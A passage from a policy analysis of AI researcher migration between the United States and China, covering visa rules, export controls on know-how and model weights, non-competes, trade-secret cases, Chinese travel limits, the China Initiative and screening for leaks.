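The newest restrictions came too late to be a major cause of the rise in retention among conference authors. Retention rose by 20 points between 2019 and 2022. It rose by another 12 by 2025, but authors submitted papers to that year's conference in May, four months before the $100,000 fee began. The 2020 proclamation, the pandemic and the growth of Chinese AI companies all came early enough to have contributed.

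Earlier survey evidence suggests that jobs matter more to researchers than visas. In autumn 2019, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from two leading AI conferences for *Skilled and Mobile* (2021). When thinking about moving, 91% said professional opportunities influenced them, while just under half named the destination's immigration policy.

The United States was the most popular destination. Of respondents living elsewhere, 58% gave themselves more than a 25% chance of moving there within three years, compared with 35% for Britain and 28% for Canada. Yet 69% of respondents living in the United States thought visa problems were a serious obstacle to good AI research there. American jobs were attractive enough in 2019 to outweigh visa rules that most researchers disliked. If Chinese jobs are now nearly as good, the same rules could lead more researchers to choose China.

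The survey measures intentions, and only 17% of those contacted completed it. Among respondents with first degrees from China, 53% gave themselves more than a 25% chance of moving to China within three years. If they judged their chances correctly, at least 13% of all respondents with Chinese first degrees should have moved in that time. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States from the same year, and 10% had gone to China after six years. The two groups are small and differ from each other, but the comparison gives no reason to think that researchers underestimated their chances of going back.

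Analysts could use the 2020 proclamation to separate the effect of visa restrictions from that of job opportunities. It affects graduates of Chinese universities with military links far more than graduates of other Chinese universities, while both groups face the same job market. An analyst could match universities on research quality and subject, then compare the share of their graduates working in China before and after 2020. If that share rose by 20 percentage points for universities with military links and 12 for the others, the 8-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the proclamation's effect. Chinese defence companies might still prefer graduates of universities with military links, so the analyst would need to check that the two groups had followed similar trends before 2020.

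#### When companies move the jobs

The causal evidence is stronger on what employers do when they can't get visas. In a 2024 study, Britta Glennon matched H-1B records with data on the foreign operations of American multinationals. The annual cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, and she compared companies that depended heavily on H-1B workers with those that did not, before and after the cut. She also used later visa lotteries, in which the number of workers each company got depended on chance.

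Companies short of visas employed more people at their foreign offices and opened offices in new countries. The increases were concentrated in China, India and Canada. The visa lotteries provide convincing evidence that the shortage caused these increases, because companies with better prospects abroad were no more likely to lose.

Most of the multinationals Glennon studied had nothing to do with frontier AI. A frontier lab may be less willing than they were to move work abroad if it wants to keep its models and methods in a few secure places. The destination also affects how far capability spreads. An American lab that opens an office in Toronto keeps control of its models, although its staff may later join Canadian companies. An office in Beijing would put its staff in the job market where Moonshot and DeepSeek recruit.

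A visa refusal can spread know-how without any researcher crossing a border. Records of international moves would not show this, but a list of each lab's offices and job advertisements might.

### Does open entry train future competitors?

Supporters of visa restrictions point to people like Yang Zhilin, who trained in the United States before founding Moonshot, and to the returnees who helped Samsung catch up in memory chips. They argue that American universities and companies are training people who will later compete with them.

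Refusing entry has its own effect on the competitor, however. Suppose the United States admits 100 Chinese researchers and that ten later go to work in China, the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found. Suppose that if it had refused all 100, 70 would have worked in China and 30 in other countries. The 70 is invented. Let *v* be how much a returnee contributes to Chinese AI compared with someone who never left. Refusal then helps China if:

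70 > 10*v*, or *v* < 7

China gains from the visa refusal unless American experience makes a researcher at least seven times as valuable to China. That threshold assumes fewer departures than Stanford found among recent Chinese doctoral graduates, about 83% of whom remain in the United States after five years. If the other 17% all went to China, the threshold would fall to about four.

For most researchers, a multiple of four or seven seems too high. DeepSeek's staff trained largely in China, which suggests that Chinese training is a good substitute for training abroad. But one or two people could be worth far more than the average. Yang may have been worth 70 ordinary researchers to Moonshot, and restriction looks better if there are many like him.

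Visa officers cannot tell at the interview which researchers will go to China and found a lab that reaches the frontier. Of the 100 researchers followed from 2019, only one is known to have done so. Refusing all 100 to stop that one would have been wrong 99 times. Even if screening made each refusal ten times as likely to be correct, nine in ten refusals would still be wrong.

The United States would also have lost the 87 who stayed, including professors who can recruit the next group of students. This loss is much easier to predict than the benefit of preventing a future rival.

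The argument for limits is stronger for people who already know a frontier lab's unpublished methods, because *v* could be very high for them. But they are already in the country, so rules on student entry come too late. Rules on vetting and departure are a matter for security policy.

### Decisions that depend on the forecast

If migration predicted frontier capability well, a government could respond to individual researchers' moves. If a foreign lab with ample compute began hiring people who had trained frontier models, the government could quickly offer permanent residence to others with the same experience. It might also revise its estimate of how soon the lab's country would catch up. Both decisions require names, dates and knowledge of what each person worked on, which visa totals don't include.

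A good forecast would also help a country trying to enter the field. If a team of ten experienced people greatly raised the country's chance of building a frontier model, it would be worth giving them visas, money and compute together. If compute were the main obstacle, as it seems to have been in the United Arab Emirates, the government should secure compute first.

Most ordinary visa decisions don't require a forecast of where frontier AI capability will spread. Foreign graduates fill a large share of the AI jobs at American companies, so a shorter OPT period would leave those companies with fewer staff, whether or not the people who left helped a rival. The same applies to limits on hiring foreign professors. The case for longer work permission depends on what graduates do while in the United States, and Fry and Glennon found that more than 90% of each group they studied stayed there after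 their doctorates.

The Trump administration's main argument for the $100,000 fee doesn't depend on a forecast either. Trump said that employers were using H-1B visas to replace Americans with lower-paid workers. Testing that claim requires evidence on wages and hiring, not counts of researchers who later join Chinese labs. The fee is also poorly suited to preventing the spread of AI know-how, since it applies to people who have yet to arrive and not to students already in the country.

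## What the evidence implies for security policy

Visa rules determine who may enter a country. Once researchers join a lab, export law and employment contracts limit what they may learn, take with them or do next. China also restricts foreign travel by some of its AI researchers.

### Export rules on sharing knowledge

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. BIS explains these "deemed exports" in its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). A conversation, a document or a look at a machine can count as a release. BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it would treat someone born in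 China who later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian.

An employer needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign national if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's country. Each application covers one person and includes a CV that explains any gaps, a record of military service and a plan for keeping the licensed technology from other foreign nationals who aren't authorised to receive it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's policy is to approve applications unless it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. The employer then reports once a year on the person's visa and job. If the person has left, the report gives the reason and the new employer, if known.

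The licensing rule doesn't cover many of the people who know most. US citizens, permanent residents and refugees are exempt, and the yearly reports stop when someone gets a green card. A Chinese researcher who has spent ten years at an American lab may well have one, and the lab can then share controlled technology with that person without a licence. Taking the technology to China would still require one. BIS's *Deemed Exports* also lists exemptions for public information and for fundamental research, whose results scientists normally publish. The federal regulations on eCFR exclude deemed exports from one set of controls on chipmaking equipment and technology for China.

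Export rules currently seem to cover little of what frontier AI researchers know. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export classification for certain model weights, the trained parameters of a model. The government never enforced the rule, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew it on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this also removed the classification for weights. Some weights may still need a licence. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter in June requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. If so, withdrawing the general classification would not necessarily cancel the letter.

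Know-how is harder to control than model weights because it is harder to define. Officials can require a licence to share a file of parameters, but they would struggle to write a rule that covers a researcher's memory of which data mixtures made a model worse.

The November rule focuses on compute. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre in any country will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. This restricts one way Chinese labs could legally rent chips abroad. It may also protect American know-how indirectly, because a former employee's knowledge of how to run a huge training job is less useful to a lab that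 can't run one.

### Vetting and access inside the lab

Labs can also decide what to trust each employee with. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue that American labs can protect national security and still recruit the world's best researchers if they vet staff according to risk. A lab might check a recruit's past jobs, outside income and ties to foreign governments, then limit what the person can access. For example, someone who improves a chatbot's tone does not need to be able to copy the weights of an unreleased model.

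American AI companies mostly decide for themselves how to vet staff, although civil rights law generally bars them from rejecting applicants because of national origin. Limits on access and copying have an advantage over background checks because they apply to everyone, including staff whom nobody suspects. But they protect files much better than ideas. A researcher who took part in a failed experiment will remember the result even if they couldn't copy any files.

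### Non-competes and paid notice

A non-compete clause bars employees from joining a competitor for a set period after they leave. Some employers get a similar effect from a long notice period, during which they pay employees to stay away from work.

Non-compete law varies between the places where frontier labs work. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, voids almost all non-competes for employees. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them across the United States, but a Texas court struck the rule down, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025. British courts enforce non-competes they consider reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year while paying them. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior and technical staff if the employer pays compensation.

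The best evidence on inventors comes from Michigan, which had banned non-competes for decades until a 1985 reform of its competition law repealed the ban, apparently by accident. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patents to compare inventors in Michigan with inventors in other states that didn't enforce non-competes. Moves between employers fell by about 8% in Michigan relative to the other states. The fall was about twice as large among inventors with narrow specialities or skills tied to one firm, who most resemble frontier AI researchers.

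Marx, Singh and Fleming found in *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015) that enforcing non-competes also made Michigan's inventors, especially the most productive, more likely to leave for states that did not enforce them. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) fits this pattern. Computer industry workers changed employers more often in California than elsewhere, but workers in other Californian industries did not, so non-compete law can't be the whole explanation.

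An 8% fall in moves would not slow the spread of knowledge between AI labs by much. Suppose that a new method takes an average of *T* months to reach a competitor, that a share *s* of leaks happens through people changing jobs, and that a non-compete law cuts those moves by a fraction *r*. If leaks happen at a steady rate, the new average is:

time to spread = *T* / (1 − *rs*)

With *T* at seven months, cutting job moves by 8% raises the average to 7.6 months if job moves cause every leak, and to 7.3 months if they cause half. A 16% cut raises it to 8.3 and 7.6 months, respectively.

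Making departing researchers spend a paid year away from work should matter more to a lab than slightly reducing the number who move. A year is longer than the average gap between American and Chinese models, so a researcher who waits that long may bring details the competitor has already worked out. Judgement about which experiments to run loses value more slowly. The employer also has to pay for a year in which the researcher does no useful work, and a country that makes such terms common may put off the people it wants to attract.

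### Trade-secret suits

A company that can't stop an employee from leaving may still sue over what the employee takes. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that staff who left for OpenAI had taken source code and other confidential information. After a judge dismissed the first version in February 2026, xAI narrowed the case to one engineer, Xuechen Li, and a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI wanted Li's knowledge of reinforcement learning and post-training because OpenAI was behind in both.

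Judge Rita Lin dismissed the amended complaint in June, and xAI can't bring it again. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI induced Li to disclose secrets or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She wrote that asking candidates about past work is routine and that treating it as evidence of theft could expose any employer to a lawsuit. OpenAI says Li never worked there. Li denies wrongdoing in xAI's separate suit against him.

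Labs can legally discuss much of a candidate's experience, which is a large part of why they want to hire that person. Trade-secret law is more useful when someone copies files. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He was still a Google employee in California when he copied the files, so tracking job changes would have given no warning.

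### China's travel limits

China has gone further than the United States in restricting researchers. Since early 2026 it has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, Bloomberg reported in September. The spouses and children of some executives now also need permission to travel, even for short trips. Officials had become more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later ordered Meta to undo.

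Broader rules took effect on 15 September. The Chinese government can stop citizens from leaving if they break rules on importing or exporting technology or endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". People who commit illegal acts abroad can be banned from leaving for six months to three years after they return. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian, who considers the wording vague and expects its reach to become clear only from individual cases. Kyodo reported that the rules target executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies.

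These limits on leaving could keep know-how in China, but they also give researchers abroad a reason not to return. Someone working in California may hesitate to take a job in Beijing, or even visit family, if officials might not let them leave again. Bloomberg notes that ambitious specialists may also go abroad early in their careers, before they become important enough for officials to stop them.

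Limits on travel also make migration data harder to interpret. If fewer researchers leave China in 2027, a forecaster could mistake the effect of an exit ban for growing confidence in Chinese labs. Fewer visits would also weaken ties between researchers in China and abroad, but a register of jobs and addresses would not show that change.

### What the China Initiative did to researchers

American security policy may have encouraged researchers to leave. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative against economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academics and criminally charged two dozen. Many cases concerned undisclosed links with Chinese institutions rather than stolen secrets. Prosecutors arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,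 in January 2021 and dropped all charges a year later. By then his research group had broken up. The government stopped using the initiative's name in early 2022.

Xie and colleagues combined a survey with counts of departures. To get the counts, they searched Microsoft Academic Graph for authors with common Chinese surnames whose first paper had an American address. They counted an author as having left when the author switched from American to Chinese addresses. The totals below add up their figures for four groups of disciplines.

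| Year | Engineering and computer science | All fields |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2010 | 77 | 370 |
| 2015 | 110 | 715 |
| 2018 | 196 | 1,062 |
| 2021 | 298 | 1,490 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the trend "picked up speed" after 2018. Departures rose by about 143 people a year after 2018, compared with 87 between 2010 and 2018, but the annual growth rate across all fields fell slightly, from 14% to 12%. In engineering and computer science, the rate rose from 12% to 15%. If departures in those two fields had kept growing by 12% a year, there would have been about 278 in 2021, 20 fewer than the actual number. If they had kept rising by the same number of people each year, there would have been about 241, or 57 fewer.

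Even those 20 to 57 people may not have left because of the China Initiative. They may have left because of the pandemic, which began in 2020, or because Chinese universities were spending more on research. The last year's figure is also too high because the data end in December 2021, so an author who used only a Chinese address that year but returned to an American one in 2022 would count as having left. A stronger test would compare Chinese-origin scientists with other foreign scientists in the same departments, who also went through the pandemic but didn't face the same suspicion.

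The survey reached 1,304 Chinese-American academics between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% had considered avoiding them in future. The study's figure of 72% who did not feel safe as researchers combines 51% who felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure. Still, 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

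These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-American academics in general. A group set up in response to Gang Chen's case distributed the survey through its members and professional associations, and nobody knows how many people received it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people affected by the initiative were more likely to answer and may have exaggerated its harm. Many respondents also had other reasons to feel uneasy, since 83% had been insulted outside work in the previous year. A separate survey at five universities had a known response rate of 32%, and 32% of its respondents had thought about moving to Asia.

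Scientists who think about leaving also may not leave, and Xie and colleagues note that very few have returned compared with the number who stay. The survey's evidence of fear is stronger than the departure counts' evidence of an exodus. Fear still harms security, because scientists who avoid federal grants do less work for the government, and those who expect suspicion may be slower to report an approach from a foreign company.

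### Screening for leaks

Suppose that a 2019 rule had kept all 100 Chinese-origin researchers in Carnegie's follow-up away from sensitive work, on the assumption that they would return to China. Ten had gone there by late 2025, so the rule would have needlessly restricted the other 90, as well as any of the ten who took nothing secret with them. Moving home is legal, and some of the ten became professors who may never have worked on anything confidential.

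The next example uses invented numbers to distinguish returning home from leaking secrets. Of 1,000 researchers, 100 return home and 900 stay, and five from each group pass secrets to a foreign company. The third screen in the table flags unusual copying of files. In the example, it catches eight of the ten leakers and wrongly flags 2% of the other researchers.

| Whom the lab restricts | People restricted | Leakers among them | Share who are leakers |
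|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone with the same country of origin | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Everyone who will later go home | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Anyone who copies files in an unusual way | 28 | 8 | 29% |

Even if a screen perfectly predicted who will return, 95 of every 100 people it flagged would not be leakers, and it would miss half the leakers. Ding's case shows how a leaker can be missed, since he copied files while still working for his employer. The copying screen does better because copying is closer to the harm, but it would miss leakers who rely on memory.

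Some precautions are reasonable even when the success rate is low. If a restriction creates a burden *C* for each person it covers and prevents a loss *L* when that person is a leaker, it is worth imposing when the chance of a leak is greater than *C*/*L*. Requiring a colleague's approval to copy model weights is a small burden, so it may be worthwhile for everyone even if only one person in 1,000 would misuse them. Barring someone from a whole field because of where they were born does great harm to that person and the lab, and would require much stronger evidence.

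### Early warning from clusters of departures

Monitoring researchers' moves can still be useful because a few people can hold most of the knowledge that matters. Examples include the 18 core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 and the 30 engineers who followed Miin Wu to Taiwan. If a government noticed several members of one training team joining the same foreign lab, it could revise its forecast months before the lab released a model, much as Meta's hiring drive preceded its recovery.

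Some clusters of departures happen by chance. Suppose a lab has 50 teams of ten people, and each person has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least three people leave a particular team in the same quarter is only about 0.2%. But across all 50 teams and four quarters, the chance of at least one such cluster is about 31%. An analyst who watches every team will get false alarms fairly often.

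Departures are a much stronger signal when several people join the same company, because they have probably talked to each other or to the same recruiter. People who leave for different places have probably acted separately. When several do join the same company, the analyst should find out whether it has enough compute to use what they know. A shared move is not evidence of wrongdoing, since colleagues often like to keep working together.

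### Tracking totals or tracking names

Governments can monitor researchers through national totals or through lists of named people. These two methods reveal different information and can harm different people.

| | Totals | Named people |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Show the long-term supply of researchers but hide the moves of small teams | Show who left, what they worked on and who hired them |
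| Privacy | Little risk if the groups are large | Serious risk, because the list records individuals' careers |
| Discrimination | Can encourage blanket rules against one nationality | Depends on who goes on the list and why |

Names are more useful than totals for forecasting frontier capability, because losing a few people who have trained frontier models barely changes the totals. But a list of names can also do more damage. If a security list contained mistaken identities like those in DeepSeek's author profiles, an innocent person could lose their job. Chinese researchers would probably be misidentified most often.

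A list based on people's roles would be fairer and probably more accurate than one based on origin. Someone who led the post-training of a frontier model would be on the list whether they grew up in Ohio or Wuhan, while a Chinese student working on published theory would not. People should be able to see and correct their entries.

The government may not need to hold the names. Labs already know who worked on each model. Companies with deemed-export licences already tell BIS when a licensed employee leaves and where the person went, if they know. A lab could report only that, for example, four people from one training team had joined the same foreign company, and give names if investigators had specific evidence of theft. Entries should also expire, because the frontier moves so fast that details of a model trained two years ago are unlikely to help anyone reach it.
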